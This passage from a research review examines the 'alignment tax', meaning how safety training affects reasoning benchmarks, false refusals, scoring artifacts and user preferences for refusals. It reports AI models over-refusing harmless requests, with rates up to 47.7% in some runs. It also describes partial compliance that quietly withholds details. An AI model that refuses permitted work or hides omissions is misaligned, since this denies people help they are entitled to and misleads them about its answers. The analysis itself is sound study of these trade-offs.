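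Short reasoning did no such harm. On the 32B model it preserved accuracy and cut successful attacks from 52.0% to 1.3%, while refusals without reasoning cut them only to 26.7%. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar result outside safety research. A 32B model trained on the shortest of ten solutions to each problem scored 2.8% higher in mathematics, in relative terms, than a version trained on randomly chosen solutions, and it used fewer tokens. So a developer can't assume that shorter reasoning after safety training means a loss of ability without checking the answers.

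Length also does not explain over-refusal in models that answer without reasoning first. When Kim and Kim cut the rationales in their safety data to one sentence, false refusals changed only slightly, rising in some tests and falling in others. Training on their longest answers, which combined a stock refusal with a rationale, led to almost as many false refusals as training on the stock refusal alone.

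Two other features of Huang and colleagues' training could have enlarged the loss. They included no harmless questions, and they used a learning rate of 0.00005, ten times the rate that Zhang, Loye and colleagues recommend. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. In tests on the 7B model, rates above the recommended one markedly reduced reasoning accuracy and made the model less safe.

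### The same refusals at a lower price

If short refusals themselves destroyed reasoning, every method of training on them would do so. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained three reasoning models on DirectRefusal in two ways. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix W and learns a small correction to it:

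W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million weights. When the rank r is 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so training adjusts only 8,000 numbers. The factor α scales the correction.

LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their accuracy close to the original on tests of mathematics, science and programming, with slight drops in a few cases. Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that this is because refusing requires changing the weights in very few directions, while full fine-tuning changes them in dozens, including some that reasoning depends on. LoRA did not have the same benefit for an ordinary chat model, where the ability at risk was following instructions.

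In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the data instead. They suspected that the damage comes from training a model on text unlike its own, so they had the model rewrite each refusal and its reasoning in its own words, discarded failed rewrites, and trained on the result.

For *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had the model write the safety data from scratch. Before each harmful request, they added a sentence telling the model that the request was harmful and that it should refuse. The model then reasoned its way to a refusal. They used a safety classifier to remove unsafe answers and trained the model on the rest, without the added sentence. The training data also included the model's normal answers to harmless requests.

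Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, used reinforcement learning on a mixture of safety and reasoning tasks. At each step, they calculate the direction in which the weights should move for safety, g_s, and for reasoning, g_r. When the two conflict, they remove the conflicting part of the safety update:

g̃_s = g_s − [min(0, g_s · g_r) ÷ ‖g_r‖²] × g_r

Suppose a model has only two weights, with g_r = (1, 0) and g_s = (−2, 3). Their dot product is −2, so the correction adds 2 × (1, 0) to g_s, which gives (0, 3). The safety update still changes the second weight but no longer moves the first in the direction that hurts reasoning.

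The table compares average accuracy after each new method with accuracy after an older safety training method. The older method is DirectRefusal in the first four rows and training on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples with long safety reasoning, in the last two. Each paper used its own mix of tests, so the rows are not comparable.

| Method and model | Before | Older safety training | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
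| Rewritten refusals, s1.1-7B | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 |
| Rewritten refusals, s1.1-32B | 68.4 | 47.0 | 60.1 |
| ThinkSafe, Qwen3-4B | 74.5 | 74.3 | 77.2 |
| ThinkSafe, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 67.7 | 62.9 | 67.6 |
| SAVeR², DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.5 | 61.5 | 64.8 |
| SAVeR², DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 73.4 | 68.7 | 73.8 |

Rewriting reduced s1.1-7B's capability loss from 39.3 points to 9.1, while the average share of safe answers on three tests fell only from 99.5% to 96.3%, compared with 38.3% before any safety training. In one example from Xie and colleagues, the rewritten thought is "For safety, I must not answer this question," which is barely longer than the sentence it replaced. If the example is typical, the brevity of the training data was not the main cause of the loss. Long reasoning in the data did not protect this model either, since it lost 17 points after ordinary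 fine-tuning on STAR-1.

Lee and colleagues found more direct evidence for the mismatch. They trained two reasoning models of similar size from different families, each on safety data written by the other. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy when trained on the other model's data, but less than 1 point when trained on its own. The missing reasoning still matters somewhat. When they removed the reasoning from refusals but kept it for harmless requests, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B's score dropped from 67.6 to 64.1, and the model became less safe.

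In Lee and colleagues' main results, ThinkSafe raised reasoning accuracy in four of the seven models and lowered it by less than a point in the other three. On Qwen3-4B, it also cut harmful answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 38.2% to 9.6%. *AdvChain* (2025), which trains a model to correct its own wavering about a request, left mathematics and programming scores within 2 points of the original model's.

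### Is the loss inevitable?

Training on the same DirectRefusal data lowered s1.1-7B's score by 39.3 points under full fine-tuning and Qwen3-4B's by 0.2 points under LoRA, while Qwen3-8B's score rose by 1.9 points. The effect varies so much with the model and the training method that it can't be a fixed consequence of learning to refuse. Results also differ between papers for the same model. Huang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data. On the three tests they share, the average loss was 30.9 points in the earlier paper and 16.5 in the later one. Most of the difference comes from MATH500, where the trained model scored 48.8 in one paper and 74.4 in the other.

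Whether the loss can reach zero is harder to say, because a preserved score has several possible explanations besides a free gain in safety.

The simplest explanation for a capability score that doesn't fall after safety training is that the model learned nothing. When Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on the original DirectRefusal data with a memory-saving form of LoRA, its reasoning average was 58.0, slightly above the starting point, but its safety average stayed at 38.3%. With rewritten data and the same settings, reasoning rose to 59.2 and safety to 98.7%, which is much better evidence against a necessary tradeoff. Lee and colleagues' result for DirectRefusal on Qwen3-4B is closer to the first case, because harmful answers on HarmBench fell only from 38.2% to 33.1%.

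Extra practice can also cover a loss. Sun, Liu and colleagues trained on mathematics and programming problems alongside the safety tasks, so an unchanged average could combine damage from one with improvement from the other. The 7B model's average fell by only 0.7 points, but its programming score on LiveCodeBench fell from 39.8 to 33.7. On the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, they report a small decrease on MMLU, from 86.6 to 85.3. (They use a model to grade some of the knowledge questions, so this is not purely a test without a judge.)

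Safety training can also make a model refuse more harmless prompts without much loss of reasoning, and a mathematics benchmark would not detect this. DirectRefusal left Qwen3-4B's reasoning almost unchanged but raised its refusals of harmless XSTest questions from 0.8% to 32%. With SAVeR², the 7B model refused an average of 47.7% of the harmless prompts in three tests, up from 4.7%. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22.3%. The reasoning results in the table above appear to come from the version that refused 47.7%, because the safety scores match.

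ThinkSafe avoids most of these objections on Qwen3-4B, where safety improved a lot, reasoning scores didn't fall, and refusals of harmless questions rose only to 2.8%. But the result covers only small models and four reasoning tests. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, STAR-1 made the model safer than ThinkSafe did but lowered its reasoning score by 3.2 points, so choosing the safest of those versions still means losing some reasoning ability.

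### Answers behind the refusals

A lower benchmark score can also mean that the model has the answer and declines to give it. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, call this the alignment veto. They asked 26 models questions from opinion surveys in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa, and compared the answers with those of people in each country. For an answer ŷ and a survey average y, the accuracy score is

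1 − |ŷ − y| ÷ (highest option − lowest option)

If people average 3 on a scale from 1 to 4 and the model says 2, it scores 1 − 1/3 = 0.67.

Researchers tested OLMo-32B at three stages of training on 29 questions about subjects that safety training tends to target, such as religious tolerance and domestic violence. The last column shows the results when each refusal is counted as zero, as many benchmarks do.

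| Training stage | Refused | Accuracy of answers given | Score if refusals count as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | 9.3% | 0.599 | 0.54 |
| DPO | 18.6% | 0.670 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 | 0.43 |

Between the last two stages, the final column falls by a fifth, while the accuracy of the answers the model gives hardly changes. Reporting only the final column would make over-refusal look like lost knowledge.

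The steady accuracy could reflect selection bias, since the model may be refusing the questions it would have got wrong, so Zahraei and colleagues also examined the refused questions. When a model begins to refuse, it still assigns a probability to each permitted answer. Across the models, the average answer implied by these probabilities scored 0.718, compared with 0.690 for answers the models gave freely. When the researchers suppressed the internal direction associated with refusal, the model gave the answer it had withheld.

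This is good evidence that refusal can hide knowledge, but only on a narrow subject. Matching a survey average takes a different skill from solving an equation, and refused answers were no longer more accurate on average across a wider set of 222 sensitive questions. Refusal also can't explain why the 32B model in Zhang, Loye and colleagues' experiment lost 40 points on MATH500, since its refusals of harmless questions hardly increased.

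### How strict is a check for lost capability?

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for training methods to mitigate ten faults, including deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, trained small open models for about half an hour at a time. A separate program scored every trained model on MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval. It rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests was entirely below the same model's interval before that training.

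For all ten faults, the agents found methods that passed this check and reduced the fault, including on a test they had never seen. Some ideas from experienced human researchers improved safety but failed the check and scored zero because they damaged a capability. About three-quarters of the agents' methods trained the model on its own outputs, as ThinkSafe does, though the rules had forbidden the agents to use a stronger model's outputs.

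So a developer can reduce these faults without a large loss on three common tests, but small losses could go unnoticed. Suppose a test has 500 questions and the original model gets 70% right. The confidence intervals for the original and trained models each extend about 4 points either way, so the program would reject the method only if the score fell by about 8 points. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their methods may harm capabilities they didn't measure.

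A stricter check requires evidence that the loss is small. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, counted an ability as preserved only if the 90% confidence interval for the change lay entirely within 5 points of zero and at least seven of eight repeated runs stayed within 5 points. Under this rule, an ability can't pass just because a small or noisy test found no difference. Yuan trained a 4B model with a form of DPO on questions about company filings, not on safety data. The model's score for extracting facts from a passage fell by 0.55 points and passed. Its score for writing structured commands fell by 3.52 points and failed, because the interval was too wide to rule out a loss of more than 5 points. Its score for sorting questions into five categories fell by 30 points.

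### When the test punishes long answers

Overly strict scoring also produced an apparent loss in Yuan's experiment. Partway through training, measured accuracy at extracting facts was 61.6% because the scoring program required an exact match and the model had begun to write section names differently, for instance "1" where the known answer was "Item 1". Once the program ignored such differences, accuracy was 98.8%. The 30-point loss in sorting questions remained under the corrected scoring. That task required a bare label, and much of the training had rewarded analytical answers of about 200 words over versions half as long. Yuan notes the connection but doesn't claim that rewarding longer answers caused the loss.

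Older benchmarks often score answers by word overlap, which can penalize length more directly. The usual measure is F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the known answer, and recall is the share of the known answer's words that appear in the model's. Suppose the question is when a bridge opened and the known answer is "1932". The reply "1932" has an F1 of 1. The reply "The bridge opened to traffic in 1932" has perfect recall, but only one of its six words matches (the standard scoring ignores "the"), so its F1 is 2 × 1/6 ÷ (1/6 + 1) = 0.29. The longer reply is just as correct and would probably please a human reader more.

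F1 penalizes extra words, which is the reverse of a judge's bias toward long answers. Training that adds explanations or cautions would lower F1 even if the model lost no knowledge, and a loss of knowledge could go unnoticed if training also made answers shorter and so raised F1.

Scoring by word overlap casts some doubt on the earliest estimates of the alignment tax. SQuAD and DROP, two of the tests on which InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3, normally use F1, which penalizes words that aren't in the reference answer. Part of the drop could therefore have come from answering in full sentences, and the remedy, mixing pretraining text back into training, might have restored short answers as well as skill. Overlap can't explain the loss on HellaSwag, where the model only chooses among given endings. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin et al., 2023) also measured losses on reading comprehension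 and translation, and found that averaging the weights from before and after training gave a good compromise. Both studies used models far weaker than current ones, and neither isolated the effect of training models to refuse, so their figures are mainly of historical interest.

Modern reasoning tests usually check only the final answer, so they don't penalize explanation, but length can still affect the score. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together, so a model that is still working when it reaches the limit may get no credit. Before any safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model without the long reasoning, scored 57.4. Unfinished reasoning is one possible cause of the gap. If so, safety training that shortened the reasoning could gain points by finishing in time while losing others through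 worse reasoning, and the reported loss would be too small. Retesting s1.1-7B before and after safety training with a much higher limit would separate the two effects.

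## What human raters and users prefer

Benchmarks with known answers can't cover most of what people ask a chatbot for, such as advice, explanations and drafts, so these responses are usually evaluated by human preference. If people favor long answers as much as a judge does, the judge is predicting their choices correctly, even though this report has so far treated its preference for length as an error. In that case, correcting its scores for length makes the predictions worse.

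### Do people share the taste for length?

Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge almost 50,000 pairs of answers that Chatbot Arena's users had already voted on. According to a regression, when an answer is one standard deviation longer, its estimated chance of winning rises by 10.8 percentage points with users, 5.8 with GPT-4o and 13.5 with Llama.

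Compared with these users, GPT-4o gave length too little credit and Llama gave it slightly too much. Setting the effect of length to zero would move both judges further from the human votes. (Dubois and colleagues' correction did bring AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's, but their judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which may reward length more than GPT-4o does.)

Better models may write longer answers, so the 10.8-point figure doesn't show that users like extra words. When *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) also controlled for which model wrote each answer, the figure for users fell to 7.9 points.

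Researchers corrected human ratings for length before LLM judges became common. In *RLAIF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google trained one summarization model with human feedback and another with AI feedback. Human raters preferred the first model's summaries to those of a model trained with neither kind of feedback 73% of the time, and the second model's 71% of the time. A regression estimated that these rates would be 61% and 59% if the summaries were equally long, so more than half of each model's margin above 50% was associated with longer summaries.

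People therefore tend to prefer longer answers, as many judges do, and sometimes strongly. Hu and colleagues' raters chose concise GPT-4 Turbo answers over ordinary ones only 11% of the time. But all these people compared answers that differed in content as well as length, so the results don't show whether people would reward pure padding, as some judges do, or penalize it, as several judges from 2026 do.

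### What a refusal costs with voters

Pasch mainly studied refusals. To find them, Pasch labeled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier on them, which was right 88% of the time on answers not used in training. In an ethical refusal, the model declines a request because it seems unsafe, illegal or inappropriate. A technical refusal occurs when the model lacks an ability or some information, such as today's gold price.

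Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons, while ordinary answers won 36%. These figures leave out ties, which were common, presumably because both models often refused the same prompt. The table counts each tie as half a win and adds the verdicts of the two judges.

| Win rate (%) | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 51.5 | 50.5 | 51.5 |
| Ethical refusals | 28.5 | 40.5 | 34.5 |
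| Technical refusals | 35.5 | 34.0 | 28.5 |

The drop from 36% to 8% is not corrected for length, but Pasch also ran a regression that controlled for the length of both answers, which model wrote the answer, and whether the other answer was also a refusal. In that regression, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of an outright win by 37.5 points. This is more than the raw gap of 28, probably because the regression accounts for pairs in which both models refused. When the other model gave an ordinary answer, an ethical refusal won only 4% of the time.

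So brevity doesn't seem to explain why refusals lose. The correction is rough, though. It assumes that an extra hundred characters help a one-line refusal as much as a full answer, and 87% of the answers used to estimate this effect were ordinary ones.

The two judges penalized ethical refusals less than users did. An ethical refusal lost 23 points with users, 17 with Llama and 10 with GPT-4o. The judges were no more lenient than users on technical refusals, which lost 16 points with users, 16.5 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. Pasch calls the difference a moderation bias and suspects that it comes from the judges' safety training, though the data can't confirm this. An LLM judge can overstate how much users dislike short answers and, in the same evaluation, understate how much they dislike ethical refusals.

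The judges may have been right to be lenient if the requests were harmful, but OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal. These included lighthearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Users favored refusals only slightly more often when the prompt was flagged (11% of comparisons) than when it was not (7%).

### Whether people write again

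Chatbot users normally see one answer and decide whether to continue. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW* ("Refusal Aversion in the Wild"), used two public collections of chat logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, to estimate how a refusal affects whether the user sends a second message.

The method uses the randomness in a model's output to separate the effect of a refusal from the effect of the prompt. People who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the response, so comparing all refused users with all answered ones would be misleading. In the logs of GPT-4 Turbo, for example, the same request for a story about a character from the film *Encanto* appears ten times. The model refused it nine times and answered it once, so chance largely decided who got an answer.

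Few prompts repeat so exactly, so Kireyev also used statistical models to compare similar ones. For a prompt with content and risk score X, one model predicts e(X), the probability of a refusal, and another predicts m(X), the probability that the user would write again after an answer. Y is 1 if the user did write again and 0 otherwise. The estimated effect of refusal on the people who were refused is

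effect = (1/N) × { Σ over refused [Y − m(X)] − Σ over answered [e(X) ÷ (1 − e(X))] × [Y − m(X)] }

where N is the number of refused conversations. The first sum compares what refused users did with what the model expects they would have done after an answer. The second corrects that model's errors, giving most weight to answered prompts that resemble refused ones.

In one of the refused *Encanto* conversations, the user left, although the model gave a 29.3% chance of another message after an answer. That conversation contributes 0 − 0.293 = −0.293 to the total. The user who got the story also left, despite a predicted chance of 37.1%, which suggests that the predictions for such prompts are too high. With e(X) at 0.497, this conversation contributes +0.37. (The two predictions differ because each comes from a model trained without that conversation.)

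Kireyev applied the method to 15 models, some in two sets of conversations, and got 13 estimates precise enough to use. In seven, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The drop was 17.4 points for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, 13.4 for the November 2023 version and 9.8 for the January 2024 version. For the open model Koala-13B, adjustment reduced the raw gap from 21 points to about 3.

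GPT-4o lost 7.6 points in general traffic but only 2.9 in a sample made up entirely of riskier prompts. How much a model loses by refusing therefore depends on who is asking as well as on the model.

These estimates could be wrong if something outside the data, such as a style of phrasing, affected both the refusal and the user's decision to leave. Such a factor would have to more than triple the odds of refusal to overturn six of the 13 estimates, but a weaker one could overturn the other seven.

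A larger problem for measuring an alignment tax is that users who write again aren't necessarily satisfied. Someone may leave because they got a good answer, or stay to argue with a refusal. After refusals by GPT-3.5 Turbo in one set of logs, 78% of the non-empty follow-up messages repeated or escalated the refused request. It would therefore be odd to treat that model's estimated gain of 8.2 points, which has an uncertainty range that includes zero, as a benefit of refusing.

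### The refusals people mind least

Length and tact are hard to separate in refusals. When Kireyev divided GPT-4 Turbo's refusals at their median length, the penalty was 16.6 points for the short ones and 9.6 for the long ones. Among the ethical refusals that Pasch studied, an increase of one standard deviation in length raised the chance of winning by 9 points. A longer refusal often includes an explanation or an alternative, so people may be responding to that content rather than to the number of words.

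The experiment in *Let Them Down Easy!* varied the kind of refusal directly. Each of its 480 participants saw a series of requests, each with a harmless or harmful motive to imagine. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for material to offend people. The participant then read one of five kinds of ready-made response and rated it on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and frustration:

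- a flat refusal
- a refusal with reasons
- a refusal that offers related information
- partial compliance, which withholds details without saying so
- a full answer

People liked full answers best, even when their assigned motive was harmful. Of the other four response types, they disliked partial compliance least. It reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal, while the motive made almost no difference. A flat refusal is also much shorter than the alternatives, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of tact from the effect of length.

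However, the participants were role-playing and didn't need the missing details, so they had little reason to notice or mind the omission. Someone who relied on such an answer might rate it well and discover the gap later. Human ratings can therefore understate how much withholding content hurts users, and a developer who trains on them may teach a model to be vague instead of openly declining.

Models rarely refuse in the ways people mind least. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, refusals contain few apologies or other softening phrases and typically criticize the request. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. Across all the models, only 1% of refusals cited an inability to help, though Pasch found that users penalize this kind of refusal less.

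### Safer answers that raters found more helpful

Yuan and colleagues used human reviewers to check the automatic grades for safe-completion training, OpenAI's alternative to flat refusals. The reviewers compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, drawn from real ChatGPT use. Three to five people judged each pair of answers without knowing which model wrote which. They also didn't see OpenAI's safety policy, so they judged safety by their own standards.

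One pair of models differed only in the kind of safety training. The other pair was o3, which was trained to refuse, and GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained on safe completions. These two models also differ in many other ways.

| | Same model, two kinds of safety training | o3 and GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal-trained model more helpful | 30% | 32% |
| Tie | 17% | 12% |
| Safe-completion model more helpful | 53% | 56% |
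| Answers rated safe, refusal training | 87% | 85% |
| Answers rated safe, safe completion | 90% | 90% |

With ties counting half, the safe-completion models won about 62% of comparisons in both cases, and the reviewers saw no loss of safety. The refusal-trained model in the controlled pair could therefore have been more helpful without being less safe.

The paper doesn't report answer lengths. Safe completions are probably longer than flat refusals, so a preference for length may have added to the 62%. Length is unlikely to explain all of it, because the extra words often contain something the user can act on, such as which safety standard to consult. Publishing the win rate for pairs of similar length, with flat refusals counted separately, would show how much of the gain isn't due to length.

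Both models in each pair had safety training, so the comparison shows how much a better method recovers. It doesn't measure the full alignment tax, which is how far either model falls short of one without any safety training.

### When doctors choose

Clinicians judging medical advice should be better able than visitors to Chatbot Arena to tell whether an answer is correct. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 26,804 choices that more than 700 clinicians made between chatbot answers to clinical questions. The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. The answers they preferred were longer on average than the ones they rejected.

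The title of Elhassan and colleagues' paper suggests that those longer answers were no safer, a claim that rests largely on a ranking of models. Clinicians preferred GPT-OSS-120B to all the others, yet 18% of its harmlessness ratings were negative, compared with 5% for third-ranked DeepSeek-Chat. But different models answered different questions, some of them much harder, and Elhassan and colleagues warn against comparing the figures directly.

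Ratings of two answers to the same question are better evidence. About 5,200 comparisons had them:

| Criterion | Preferred answer rated better | Rated the same | Rated worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54% | 42% | 4% |
| Accuracy | 61% | 37% | 2% |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasize that the preferred answer was no more harmless than the other in 46% of cases, but in nearly all of those cases the two answers were rated equally harmless. When the ratings differed, clinicians preferred the more harmless answer 93% of the time. Each clinician gave both the preference and the ratings, so one overall impression may have shaped them all. Even so, the figures don't support the idea that clinicians regularly choose a longer answer over a safer one.

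The study also doesn't isolate the appeal of length. A statistical model that used accuracy and harmlessness explained the clinicians' choices about as well as one that used the "surface" features of length, clarity and completeness (0.55 and 0.59, where 1 is a perfect fit). Clarity and completeness are part of what makes medical advice useful, and the model doesn't separate their effect from that of length.

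Another reason for caution about long answers is that clinicians gave negative harmlessness ratings to 50% of the longer answers and 23% of the shorter ones. Hard cases probably get longer answers, which could explain the difference. Both percentages are above the 5% to 18% reported for individual models, so the two sets of figures can't have the same basis.

### What users choose, or what serves them

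Whether to correct a score for length depends on what helpfulness means. One view is that an answer is helpful if users choose it. People know their own purposes, and they may value a second example or a friendly opening that a researcher would call filler. On this view, a judge has a length bias only if it values length more or less than users do, so GPT-4o's scores in Pasch's data would have to be adjusted to reward length more, not less.

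The weakness of this view is that people choose between answers before using them. They can't penalize an answer for leaving out a warning they don't know about. They also prefer compliance when told to imagine a harmful purpose, and that compliance may harm other people.

Alternatively, an answer is helpful if it serves the user's goals, whether or not the user would pick it. Padding then doesn't make an answer more helpful and may waste the reader's time, while missing advice makes it less helpful even if nobody notices. Yuan and colleagues partly adopt this view in training, which rewards a model for supporting "the user's underlying well-being and goals", including by refusing with good reasons. But somebody has to decide what serves the user, and a developer who decides this could define helpfulness so that its own model's refusals never count as unhelpful. Independent reviewers, like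 those who compared the safe-completion models, offer some protection against this.

The size of the tax depends on how it is defined, as a hypothetical model illustrates. After safety training, the model refuses ten more prompts in every hundred, and three of those ten are harmful. Pasch's regression comparing users with judges implies that an ethical refusal lowers the win rate with users by about 30 points when ties count as half a win, so the ten refusals lower the overall win rate by 3 points. The model also drops some filler that users liked, which lowers the win rate by another 2 points, and some advice that users didn't miss but that an expert would value at 1 point.

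| Change after safety training | Tax if helpfulness is what users choose | Tax if it is what serves them |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses seven harmless requests | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Refuses three harmful requests | 0.9 | 0 |
| Drops filler | 2.0 | 0 |
| Drops useful advice | 0 | 1.0 |
| Total, in points | 5.0 | 3.1 |

The second definition doesn't always give the smaller tax. If an expert valued the missing advice at 4 points, the total would be 6.1, and human votes would understate the loss. To find out which case applies, researchers could let people act on the answers, by repairing the bicycle or sending the letter, and then ask them to choose again.
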